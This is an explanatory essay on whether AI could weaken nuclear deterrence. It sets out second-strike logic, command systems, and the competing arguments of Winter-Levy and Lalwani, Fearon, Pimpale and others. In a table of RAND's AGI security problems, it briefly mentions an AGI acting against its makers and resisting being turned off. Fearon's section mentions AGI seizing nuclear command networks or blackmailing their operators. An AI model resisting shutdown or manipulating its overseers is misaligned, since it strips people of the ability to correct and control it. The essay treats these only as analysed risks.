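# Nuclear deterrence as a channel of AI's effects on international security

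## How nuclear deterrence works and where AI could touch it

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading another state from an attack or other serious hostile act by keeping the ability to respond with nuclear weapons. It has shaped relations between the major powers since the early Cold War. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and some of them are racing to develop artificial intelligence (AI). Analysts disagree about how much AI will change relations between these states, and how. It could make some much richer, give some better conventional forces, or alter nuclear deterrence itself, along with the command and warning systems behind it. The central dispute is whether nuclear weapons will still limit what a state that leads in AI can do to a nuclear-armed rival. A related dispute is whether the greater danger is a deterrent that stops working or a launch by mistake.

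### Deterrence and the second strike

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace set out the standard account of deterrence on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A state holds back if it thinks reaching its objective would require too much sacrifice or is too uncertain, or if it expects the punishment for acting to outweigh the gain. Nuclear weapons deter mainly through the threat of punishment, since few gains are worth losing one's own cities.

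A threat to retaliate against a nuclear attack works only if the weapons behind it can survive that attack. Strategists call an attack on a state's missiles, submarines, bombers and headquarters "counterforce", as opposed to an attack on cities. A counterforce first strike that destroyed everything would leave the victim unable to retaliate, but if enough weapons survived, the attacker would bring unacceptable damage on itself. The ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate on that scale is a second-strike capability, which Lalwani describes as the cornerstone of deterrence. There is no agreed figure for "unacceptable" damage, which depends on what a government values and what is at stake.

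The size of an arsenal is therefore a poor guide to its deterrent effect. The United States has 400 land-based missiles in silos, with one warhead each. An attack that destroyed nine in ten of them would leave 40 warheads. Britain carries about 40 on the one submarine it always keeps at sea, so its far smaller force could retaliate with about as many warheads, as long as nobody finds the submarine.

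An attacker has three ways to defeat a second strike, in Lalwani's account. It can destroy the weapons, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down what the victim launches. The three combine, and a simple formula shows how:

warheads that land = N × s × c × (1 − d)

N is the number of warheads the victim had, s the share that survives the attack, c the share of survivors that receives an order, and d the share that missile defences intercept. With 200 warheads, a tenth surviving, all of those receiving orders and defences stopping half, ten land. (Real cases are lumpier: a submarine survives with all its warheads or with none.)

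A disarming first strike, also called a "splendid" first strike, leaves the victim unable to retaliate. A state pursuing the more modest policy of damage limitation tries to reduce the harm an enemy's nuclear forces could do, even if it cannot destroy them all. In the example above, the attacker has limited the damage a great deal, from 200 warheads to ten, but has not disarmed its enemy. Strategists disagree about whether any government would act on such odds.

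### How nine states protect their weapons

The most recent full count is in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

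| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Land-based missile launchers | Ballistic-missile submarines | Aircraft with a nuclear role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 long-range, in silos and mobile | 13 | 60 long-range bombers, plus shorter-range aircraft |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400, all in silos | 14 | 65 long-range bombers, plus fighters |
| China | 620 | about 34 | 775, in silos and mobile | 6 | 20 bombers |
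| France | 290 | 280 | none | 4 | 50 fighters |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | none | 4 | none |
| India | 190 | about 12 | 88 | 3 | 48 |
| Pakistan | 170 | none | 126 | none | 36 |
| Israel | 90 | none | 50 | none; some submarines may carry nuclear cruise missiles | 50 |
| North Korea | 60 | none | number uncertain | none operational | none known |

Each kind of nuclear force has its own protection and weakness. Silos are hardened underground tubes in known locations, so they rely on strength and numbers for protection. An attacker has to use at least one accurate warhead on each silo, but needs fewer missiles if each carries several warheads that can hit separate targets. Kristensen and Korda note that one such missile can destroy the weapons in up to ten silos, which puts the defender under pressure to fire early in a crisis.

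Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles along roads and hide under netting or in tunnels. Russia and China use them. The United States does not, according to Winter-Levy, because the public would not accept nuclear missiles on its highways. Submarines can stay submerged for months, and most strategists consider them the hardest force to find, though it is disputed whether AI could change that. Bombers can leave their bases on warning and turn back if the alarm proves false, but they are vulnerable on the ground. In 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers at their airfields, reducing the fleet from about 67 to 60.

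As a further precaution, some states store warheads apart from their launchers. Pakistan does so, Israel probably does, and China keeps the vast majority of its warheads this way. Separate storage lowers the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. It also means most Chinese warheads could not be fired at a few minutes' notice.

Britain depends on submarines alone. It plans to buy 12 American F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement in the early 2030s, but the bombs would stay in American custody. France is close to Britain's position, with 240 of its 290 warheads assigned to submarines. North Korea depends on land-based missiles. It has tested submarine missiles but, as far as analysts can tell, has not made any operational. The same technical advance would therefore affect these states very differently. A reliable way to find submarines would threaten Britain's entire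 deterrent without affecting North Korea's, while a reliable way to track missile trucks would do roughly the reverse.

These figures are estimates, because governments keep the exact numbers secret. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that the global total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and that most of the reduction since then took place in the 1990s. The total still falls each year, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired weapons. The number available for use is rising again, by roughly 130 in the latest year, partly because analysts have revised their estimate for Russia.

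New START, the last agreement capping American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, which also ended a source of official data. On 19 November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, as Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than the other two, as the Associated Press noted in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

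### From sensor to order

Weapons that survive an attack are useless unless someone can order their launch. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the sensors, command posts, networks and people that warn of an attack, decide on a response and relay orders. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the American version as a "system of systems" with, by some estimates, more than 200 parts on the ground, in the air and in space. It has five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing forces and managing them.

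In the American system, an infrared satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine and sends the data to a command centre, where software compares the signal with the known signatures of a missile launch. An alert requires detection by at least two independent kinds of sensor, usually a satellite and then a ground radar, because a fault or natural event is unlikely to cause a false detection in both at once. Officers review the alert while computers calculate the missile's path, probable target and time to impact. The president, who alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, hears the options and chooses. Software then helps to compose a coded message to the crews, who confirm that it is genuine before acting on it.

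In India and Pakistan, councils under the prime minister decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both countries concentrate their command posts near the political centre, and Saltini and colleagues see this concentration as a possible single point of failure. China's command system is simpler and newer than the American and Russian ones, so its engineers have less Cold War equipment to work around.

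The whole chain has to work quickly, because an intercontinental missile takes roughly 30 minutes to reach its target. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Department of Defense assessment that Chinese satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. That leaves some 26 minutes, but the leader has only a few of them to deliberate. Radar cannot confirm the attack until the missile has risen above the radar's horizon, and the order has to go out, crews have to authenticate it, and the missiles have to leave before the incoming warheads arrive. A missile fired from a submarine close to the coast would leave even less time.

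How much this matters depends on whether the state has to respond before the warheads land. A government that can absorb an attack and still retaliate may wait to see what has happened and respond hours later. Under launch on warning, a state fires when its sensors report an attack, so that its vulnerable missiles are not destroyed in their silos. The leader must decide before the warheads land, on sensor evidence alone, and cannot call a ballistic missile back after launch.

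Russia and the United States have insisted for decades that they need missiles on high alert for this reason. The US Department of Defense has assessed since 2022 that China is moving to a similar posture, which it calls "early warning counterstrike". In November 2025, China reaffirmed its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The posture is compatible with that policy in principle, because a launch on warning is meant as a reply, but if the warning is false, the launch is a first strike. Anything that makes a state's forces easier to destroy also gives it a reason to fire sooner.

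### Three channels

A channel here is a route by which AI changes relations between states. The first is economic growth. AI that speeds up science and raises industrial productivity would make its owner richer, and wealth pays for armies, aid and alliances. An essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, raises the possibility of growth large enough to shift international power towards whichever state develops superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field of thought. It also gives a reason for caution. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of technology and great-power competition, has argued that broadly useful technologies such as electricity take years or decades to spread, and that a state's capacity to absorb them often matters more than having invented them, so the state that builds the best AI may not gain the most from it.

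A second channel is conventional military strength, which includes drones, non-nuclear missiles, intelligence and cyber operations. AI's more ordinary effects here would be better targeting and cheaper autonomous vehicles. The most extreme would be what the Modern War Institute essay calls a "wonder weapon", a capability that overrides cyber defences, disables command systems and outperforms anything an enemy can field. This channel overlaps with the nuclear one. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, and five of the nine nuclear states have missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. It is sensible to assign an effect to the nuclear channel once a conventional or cyber capability affects whether a state can retaliate with nuclear weapons or how it decides to.

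AI could affect nuclear deterrence through a state's second-strike capability and through its warning and decision-making. It could weaken a second-strike capability by helping an attacker find weapons, sever communications or intercept missiles. The same tools could also strengthen that capability by helping a state hide its weapons. The Modern War Institute essay describes, for example, underwater drones that adjust their signatures to pass for missile submarines. In warning and decision-making, AI might filter out false alarms or might mislead people who have only minutes to think. Militaries already use AI in parts of their command systems, though Kristensen and Korda understand this to be mainly for support work such as maintenance and training. The two kinds of effect can occur separately, since a state's weapons can be safe from attack while its warning system remains prone to error.

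### Four meanings of "matters most"

People who argue about which channel matters most are often answering different questions. They may mean the channel with the largest possible effect, however unlikely, or the one with the most likely effect. A government planning a budget may care more about which effect will come soonest. Others may mean the channel that limits what the rest can do.

That last sense is the least familiar. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States can put only limited pressure on Russia over matters the Russians care about enough, because doing so raises the risk of nuclear escalation. If he is right, deterrence can be the most important factor in the relationship even when AI does not change it at all, because it prevents effects that the other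 two channels would otherwise have.

Two analysts can accept the same estimates and still put different channels first, depending on whether they rank them by likelihood or by largest possible effect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that over ten years AI is almost certain to raise the leading state's growth rate, has an even chance of giving it markedly better conventional forces, and has a one in a hundred chance of giving it the means for a disarming first strike. Growth ranks first by likelihood, and the nuclear channel ranks last. The nuclear channel ranks first by largest possible effect, because a state that could disarm its rivals could threaten to destroy them without fear of retaliation, while a few points of extra growth would leave those rivals relatively poorer but still able to defend themselves.

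## The view that deterrence limits every other effect and will probably hold

Winter-Levy and Lalwani put nuclear deterrence ahead of the other two channels because they think it determines how much a lead in wealth or conventional arms is worth. They make the case in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025), a version of an article they wrote for the magazine Foreign Affairs, and at greater length on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Their argument has four premises:

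1. No state can dominate a rival on the rival's vital interests, such as its territory or the survival of its government, while that rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
2. AI may make the leading state much richer and better armed, but these gains cannot buy dominance over a nuclear rival whose second strike survives.
3. The stakes of competition in AI therefore depend on whether second strikes survive. If they do, the winner is a stronger state among others. If they do not, the winner could coerce its rivals almost without limit.
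4. Second strikes will probably survive.

Someone who expects AI to break deterrence can accept premises 1 to 3 and reject only premise 4. Goldstein and Salib (2025), a philosopher and a legal scholar, come close to that position in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. They consider deterrence more important than the AI race itself but are unsure whether it will hold.

Winter-Levy takes premise 1 from Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, two theorists of nuclear strategy. He says the outcome of a confrontation between nuclear powers depends less on the balance of power than on which side will run the higher risk of escalation. The political scientist James Fearon defends the same idea in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's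 Perry World House. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side may win even if it cares less about the prize. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war.

A simple calculation shows why wealth counts for little in such an auction:

highest risk worth running = cost of giving way ÷ cost of nuclear war

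Each side's losses are measured against the outcome in which it gets its way. Suppose either side would lose 100 units in a nuclear war. A defender that would lose 50 by giving up territory should accept up to a 50 per cent risk of war to keep it. A challenger that would lose only 5 by going without the territory should accept up to a 5 per cent risk, so it gives way first, however large its economy.

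In the same calculation, AI could change the result without making a disarming first strike possible. If better targeting and defences cut the damage the challenger expects from 100 units to 10, the challenger too could run a 50 per cent risk. Strategists disagree about whether such a reduction would matter much in practice. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think it would not, because a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would still devastate the United States. American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that the ability to limit losses makes American threats more credible. If they are right, the limit in premise 1 weakens gradually as the rival's surviving force shrinks.

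### Why each attack on the second strike would probably fail

To destroy a large arsenal, an attacker has to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers and silos at almost the same moment. AI would help most with the search. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and software that recognises missile trucks could shrink the area it has to search and bombard. At sea, AI could combine faint traces of submarines from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect detection to remain probabilistic, because the ocean is vast and noisy and defenders will respond with decoys, jamming and other measures.

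An attack that has to destroy every target can have a high chance of destroying each one and still probably fail. If an attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of Russia's 324 land-based long-range launchers, its chance of destroying them all would be about 4 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of destroying them all would require a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 3,000 for each launcher. Real failures would not be independent. One unnoticed flaw in the targeting software could spare dozens of launchers at once, and the attacker could not rehearse against the real targets to find it.

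An attack on the chain of command faces other obstacles. Some Chinese, Russian and American command bunkers lie at least 700 metres down in solid rock, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so finding them achieves little. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. Nuclear networks almost certainly have vulnerabilities, but an intruder would probably need to stay inside one undetected for a long time. It could test its malware only on a model built from imperfect knowledge of the system, and the defenders would also have AI.

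Even a complete communications blackout might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may contain orders to retaliate if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if its leadership was gone.

The remaining option is a missile shield. It would have less than 30 minutes to track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads. AI could improve the tracking and sorting, but it would need reliable data on the enemy's decoys, which the enemy would have good reason to hide or to falsify by staging misleading missile tests. According to Winter-Levy, an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Rivals would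 have years to respond while the United States built it, and could turn to underwater drones or smuggled bombs if they lost confidence in their missiles.

This case mostly considers these methods one at a time, which is a weakness because an attacker could combine them. Suppose again that the victim has 200 warheads. If a first strike destroyed nine in ten, 20 could still land. A cyberattack that stopped half the force from launching would leave 100, and defences that stopped four in five would leave 40. All three together would leave two. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats a perfect first strike and a perfect shield as unlikely but a combination as plausible, because the defences would only have to deal with the survivors. Winter-Levy partly concedes this, saying that a cyberattack might buy time to hunt for the remaining launchers. However,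 the combined attack would require several untested systems to work together on the first attempt.

A leader would then have to trust those systems. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it and be certain enough to order an attack.

Neither she nor Winter-Levy thinks a world in which deterrence holds would be safe. A state that fears for its missiles may build more warheads, move its launchers faster or let lower-ranking officers fire the missiles, all of which raise the risk of an accident. Horowitz (2026) writes in the Texas National Security Review that the more confidence states have in their second strikes, the less likely they seem to be to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. If so, secure weapons reduce the danger of a mistaken launch as well as that of a deliberate attack.

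### Fearon's case against unlimited AI

Fearon reaches the same forecast, but starts with how people argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, though he uses it for everything from current systems to superintelligence. He argues that if debaters may credit AGI with any power that physics allows, the possible threats are endless and nothing can protect against them. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because no safeguard would make it safe to trust even one's own government with such powers. The only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere. He calls this way of arguing "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go.

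Fearon illustrates the problem with a series of threats and responses. If AGI could break into a nuclear command network and take it over, the owner could air-gap the network, disconnecting it from outside systems. If AGI instead brainwashed or blackmailed the people who run the network, or the country's leaders, Fearon has no answer, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five most serious problems. If AGI made a perfect missile shield possible, rivals could hide small nuclear devices inside the shielded country, perhaps using drug smugglers' routes. He responds to the possibility that AGI could detect every such device with "That would really be something."

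The exchange shows how much power one has to assume for each new threat to work. It is less convincing on whether a defender would have enough time, since the defender has to notice the threat and finish a countermeasure before the attacker acts. Air-gapping also can't protect every launch order, because some have to travel by radio. For those, Fearon would rely on strong encryption and printed tables of random codes.

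He also suggests some limits that would apply to any machine. If a general privately tossed a coin to choose a line of attack, AGI could not predict the choice. It would also lack the information to forecast exactly how a complex event will turn out. A brilliant design for a drone swarm would still need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another.

The limit on forecasting matters most for a first strike, which would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody has tried in combination. For this reason, Fearon cannot see how AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that parts of the problem may be impossible for any computer to solve. This uncertainty gives a cautious leader a reason to hold back, but it does not prove that the strike would fail.

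Goldstein and Salib share Fearon's impatience with the belief in godlike machines, but they call it only the second most common mistake in debates about AI. They think the most common is underestimating how much AI could change.

### Where the allies part

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list five security problems that AGI might create. Mitre explained them to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), and Fearon evaluates each one.

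| Problem | Mitre's explanation | Fearon's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One state suddenly gains a decisive capability, such as a cyberattack that prevents any cyber retaliation | Too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or pre-emptive attacks |
| Systemic shifts | Armed forces adopt AGI at scale, which changes the balance of power in favour of those best able to use it | Too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or pre-emptive attacks |
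| Empowered non-experts | AGI acts as a "malicious mentor", guiding amateurs through the making of dangerous weapons | Deserves more attention |
| Artificial entities | An AGI acts independently, perhaps against its makers' intentions, and may resist being turned off | No considered view |
| Instability | States race for AGI, and misjudgements of its power or of rivals' intentions lead to conflict | Deserves more attention, to some extent |

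Winter-Levy and Lalwani want governments to keep checking whether second-strike forces are secure, especially in case AI advances very suddenly, because so much depends on the answer. Fearon is less worried about this because he thinks that well-designed nuclear forces will remain secure. He expects AGI to do more harm by putting weapons of mass destruction in more hands and by helping people to undermine societies from within.

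He is most worried about disease as a weapon. He writes that if AGI enabled people everywhere to design and release deadly, highly infectious pathogens, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. States have reasons to hold back, including fear of retaliation, arms-control agreements and the risk of infecting their own populations, but a lone attacker may have no such reasons. The difficulty of producing and delivering biological weapons in quantity may have helped to stop small groups so far, but a pathogen that spreads by itself would remove much of that difficulty.

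Fearon uses "mass subversion" to mean influence campaigns that spread distrust until governments and societies can no longer act together, even against the harms of AI. He expects AGI to increase scepticism and division, and considers it fanciful that AGI could quickly make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted. He describes his ranking as a guess and gives no probabilities for either danger.

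This disagreement is partly about what makes a channel matter most. Winter-Levy and Lalwani look for the factor that limits the others, while Fearon looks for the most worrying effects. Both can be right, but Fearon's examples show that deterrence does not limit every effect of AI. It restrains states that have something to lose and that others can identify as the attacker. It also does little for the great majority of countries, which have no nuclear weapons, unless a nuclear ally protects them.

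### Coercion below the nuclear threshold

Premise 1 covers only vital interests, but states also have disputes over lesser interests. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States had too little at stake for a nuclear threat to be credible. They conclude that a state with a monopoly on AGI could win proxy wars even if every rival's arsenal remained intact. If the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory, but it probably could not use nuclear threats to prevent Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

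The threshold for nuclear use may also be higher than governments claim. Russia's doctrine held that even a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025 anyway, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons, as Rose Gottemoeller recounts in *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* in Foreign Affairs. The case is limited evidence about AI leaders, because Ukraine had unusual resolve as a country fighting for its survival, and the loss of some bombers left most of Russia's second-strike forces untouched.

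A patient AI leader might try to get around premise 1. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes "salami-slicing", in which the leader makes a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, backed by propaganda and deniable attacks on the rival's industry. In the auction above, a defender facing a loss of 50 units would run a 50 per cent risk of war to prevent it. If the challenger takes those 50 units in ten equal slices, the defender should run only a 5 per cent risk over each. A defender that sees the pattern can resist by treating the first slice as a precedent worth far more than 5 units.

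The tactic is also dangerous for the challenger, because nobody knows which slice will provoke retaliation. The essay responds that AI might predict or manipulate the rival's leaders, but that the rival's own AI advisers would probably offer some protection.

States that are behind in AI can use the same grey area. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists cyberattacks on AI training and covert sabotage of data centres among the steps China might take to slow an American project. The leading state's fear of escalation would then limit how hard it could hit back.

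Premise 2 still holds in a narrower form despite these objections, since a secure second strike makes it extremely dangerous to invade a nuclear state or overthrow its government. Premise 3 requires the further assumption that the outcomes a second strike prevents matter more than everything an AI leader could gain without provoking nuclear retaliation. That may be obvious to a government that fears conquest, but the stakes of the AI race could be very high for a government that mainly fears losing allies, trade routes or influence over its neighbours, even if nuclear deterrence never weakens.

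## The view that a large lead in AI could break deterrence

Someone can reject premise 4, the forecast that second strikes will survive, without assuming that AI will have almost unlimited powers. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, more than physics, has kept states from being able to launch a disarming first strike. Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. If one state had a large lead in AI, only that state would get the savings, and its rivals could not afford to keep up.

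### Six requirements for a disarming strike

An attacker would have to do six things at once:

1. Suppress launch on warning, either with weapons that arrive too fast for a response or by disabling the warning system.
2. Track the enemy's missile submarines and destroy them all within minutes.
3. Find the mobile launchers and hit them before they move.
4. Destroy every silo, which takes an almost direct hit.
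5. Shoot down whatever the victim still manages to launch.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the moral reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all.

Pimpale expects the biggest changes in submarine hunting, missile defence and the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Radar and laser satellites would search for submarines, underwater drones would follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would target any missiles that were still launched.

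Better accuracy would weaken the taboo. Cold War missiles were inaccurate, so an attacker needed large warheads to be sure of destroying a silo, and the fallout could have killed millions. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale cites estimates that a 5-kiloton warhead would be enough if it typically landed within 50 metres of the silo, and a 0.3-kiloton warhead if it landed within 10 to 15 metres. A strike with the smallest weapons might kill tens of thousands, which Pimpale considers within the range of wars that states are willing to start. This step in the argument is weak, because a leader would still have to order hundreds of nuclear explosions, and one missed submarine could kill millions at home.

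The essay focuses on a surprise attack in peacetime, when bombers, mobile launchers and many submarines are at their bases and the attacker has to search for only a few submarines at sea. Pimpale thinks that only the United States and China could attempt it, and that either would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The economic argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio: what one side must spend to cancel each dollar of the other side's spending. For missile defence it is:

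cost-exchange ratio = cost of the interceptors needed to stop one missile ÷ cost of that missile

In Pimpale's example, a state can build another nuclear missile for $1 million, and its rival needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. The ratio of defensive to offensive cost is 10, so the rival loses a race to match missiles with interceptors. If the rival uses AI to cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, while the state without advanced AI still pays $1 million for a missile, the ratio falls to 0.1, and building more missiles no longer helps.

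These figures are illustrative and assume that one interceptor stops one missile. If misses, decoys and multiple warheads meant that each missile required ten interceptors, the ratio would rise to 1 and the advantage would disappear.

Interceptors in orbit are a harder case because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. By Pimpale's figures, it takes 10,000 in orbit to stop one missile and 100,000, costing about $20 billion, to stop ten fired together from the same place. That is $2 billion per missile stopped, or 20 times the cost of the missile even if each one cost $100 million. Pimpale responds that the shield would face only the few missiles that survived a first strike. The shield is therefore affordable only if the hunt for submarines and launchers has already succeeded.

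A rich state can also afford an unfavorable cost ratio. If its economy is 15 times the size of its rival's, it can spend $15 for every dollar the rival spends while devoting the same share of its income to the contest. Economic growth from AI could therefore weaken deterrence even if AI gave the state no special advantage in designing weapons.

Instead of building more missiles, the weaker state could sabotage its rival's AI projects or seek a treaty, though Pimpale sees little reason for the leading state to sign one. Goldstein and Salib describe more desperate measures. A state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which might cause a nuclear winter that would harm everyone. A missile shield could not prevent this. The state could also build its own version of the Soviet Dead Hand, which would fire unless someone cancelled the launch at regular intervals. Either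 measure might cost far less than the shield it defeats, but both would greatly increase the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

### Which costs AI could cut

To estimate the possible savings, Pimpale examined the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

| Type of spending | Share of total | What it pays for | How much AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers' pay and analysis; also propellant, test facilities and hardware | Most of it |
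| Sales and administration | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts, compliance and business development | Almost all of it |
| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Technicians, production engineers, materials and components | Some of it |

The table alone supports a large saving, but not a tenfold one. If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, the companies would still pay the remaining 31 to 51 per cent of their costs, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To cut costs tenfold, they would also have to save between two-thirds and four-fifths of the remainder, which includes welding, assembly and materials.

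Pimpale replies that the price of a bought component is also largely the cost of engineering labour. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, and the maker has to recover those costs from a small number of sales. Pimpale expects even larger savings on military products, because they involve more paperwork and their makers must hire people with security clearances.

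Some of these savings have little to do with AI. A larger order would spread the design cost of a star tracker over more units, whether people or AI designed it. The current American ground-based interceptor costs about $70 million, and Pimpale similarly thinks a company such as SpaceX could make it for perhaps a quarter of that without advanced AI. Pimpale forecasts that AI would then cut the price roughly sixfold, to about $3 million.

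### What engineering labour cannot speed up

The main objection is that materials, tests, factories and rocket launches do not become cheap or fast just because design does. Pimpale acknowledges this criticism in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, and the longer essay concedes much of it.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes the limit on speed:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

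Here p is the share of the time that AI can shorten and s is how many times faster AI does that part. Suppose design and analysis take up seven years of a ten-year weapons programme, and AI does them 100 times faster. Tests and construction still take three years, so the whole programme takes just over three years. Even if AI did the design and analysis instantly, it would save only a few more weeks.

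Some costs would also be hard to reduce. An American interceptor silo costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, which is seven times the cost of the $3 million interceptor it would hold. Pimpale suggests housing several interceptors together to share the expense. Mass production is a more serious problem, because it depends on practical knowledge that factory workers seldom write down. Pimpale calls this the largest technical uncertainty in missile defence, and expects production lines and the rate of rocket launches to determine how long the project takes.

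The $20 billion estimate for 100,000 orbital interceptors depends heavily on these factors. Half is for the interceptors, at $100,000 each, and half is for launching them. The launch figure assumes that each interceptor weighs one tonne and that fully reusable rockets bring the price down to $100 per kilogram. At Pimpale's figure of roughly $1,600 per kilogram for a current Falcon 9, the launches alone would cost $160 billion. A superpower could still afford that over several years, but it would have to put 100,000 tonnes into orbit. At 100 tonnes per rocket, that would take 1,000 launches, or at least 200 a year over the three to five years that Pimpale allows for construction.

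Pimpale's broader reply is that the leading state only needs to be faster than its rival, which also has to test and build its countermeasures and would have to design them without equally good AI. This is persuasive where design takes most of the time. Where manufacturing is the main delay for both sides, industrial capacity becomes more important relative to an AI lead, and Pimpale considers China stronger in industry.

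The lead would also have to last. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, but the project would take two to five years. A rival seven months behind would have similar AI long before the attacker was ready. Pimpale thinks the lead could widen if governments stopped secrets from leaking between laboratories and if better AI sped up the development of its successors.

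### A century of science in ten years

Pimpale considers technologies that engineers already understand, but AI might also speed up the underlying science. To illustrate the possible effect on submarines, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. The next ten years would then bring a century of progress at the old rate, so sensors in 2040 would be as good as those otherwise expected in 2130.

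The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines that will each serve for decades. In this scenario, before the last one made its first patrol, sensing science would be 50 years ahead of the level expected at the end of that submarine's life. This is dangerous because the side hunting for submarines can add new sensors to satellites and drones within a few years, while the side that relies on them cannot quickly replace the hulls and reactors of a whole fleet.

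Pruet and colleagues offer this as a thought experiment and do not predict a tenfold acceleration. They report that NATO's science organisation could not put numbers on how much AI might shorten its forecasts, and that experts disagree even about whether AI would shorten or lengthen them. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25 years, which is also a tenfold acceleration. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories, so that researchers keep those theories longer. The example also leaves open whether a century of ordinary progress would make submarines easy to find, which depends on the physics of the ocean.

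### Superweapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues more broadly that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, so its owner would not have to rely on any one invention. It compares the owner's potential advantage to that of the Spanish conquistadors over the Aztecs. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

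They distinguish two levels of advantage that the resulting "superweapons" could give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it overpower its rivals while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure or with much better drones. A "strategic monopoly" would remove those deterrents too. Possible routes include a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, the tracking of every mobile launcher, a missile shield, and means that nobody has yet imagined.

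This argument is hard to test because it relies on unknown weapons. Pimpale's forecast could be proved wrong if interceptors stay expensive, but no evidence could rule out a weapon that nobody can describe. Fearon calls this kind of reasoning Calvinball. Still, it would be wrong to dismiss the possibility altogether. Pruet and colleagues point out that the quantum algorithm for breaking encryption, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and capable generative AI all came as surprises.

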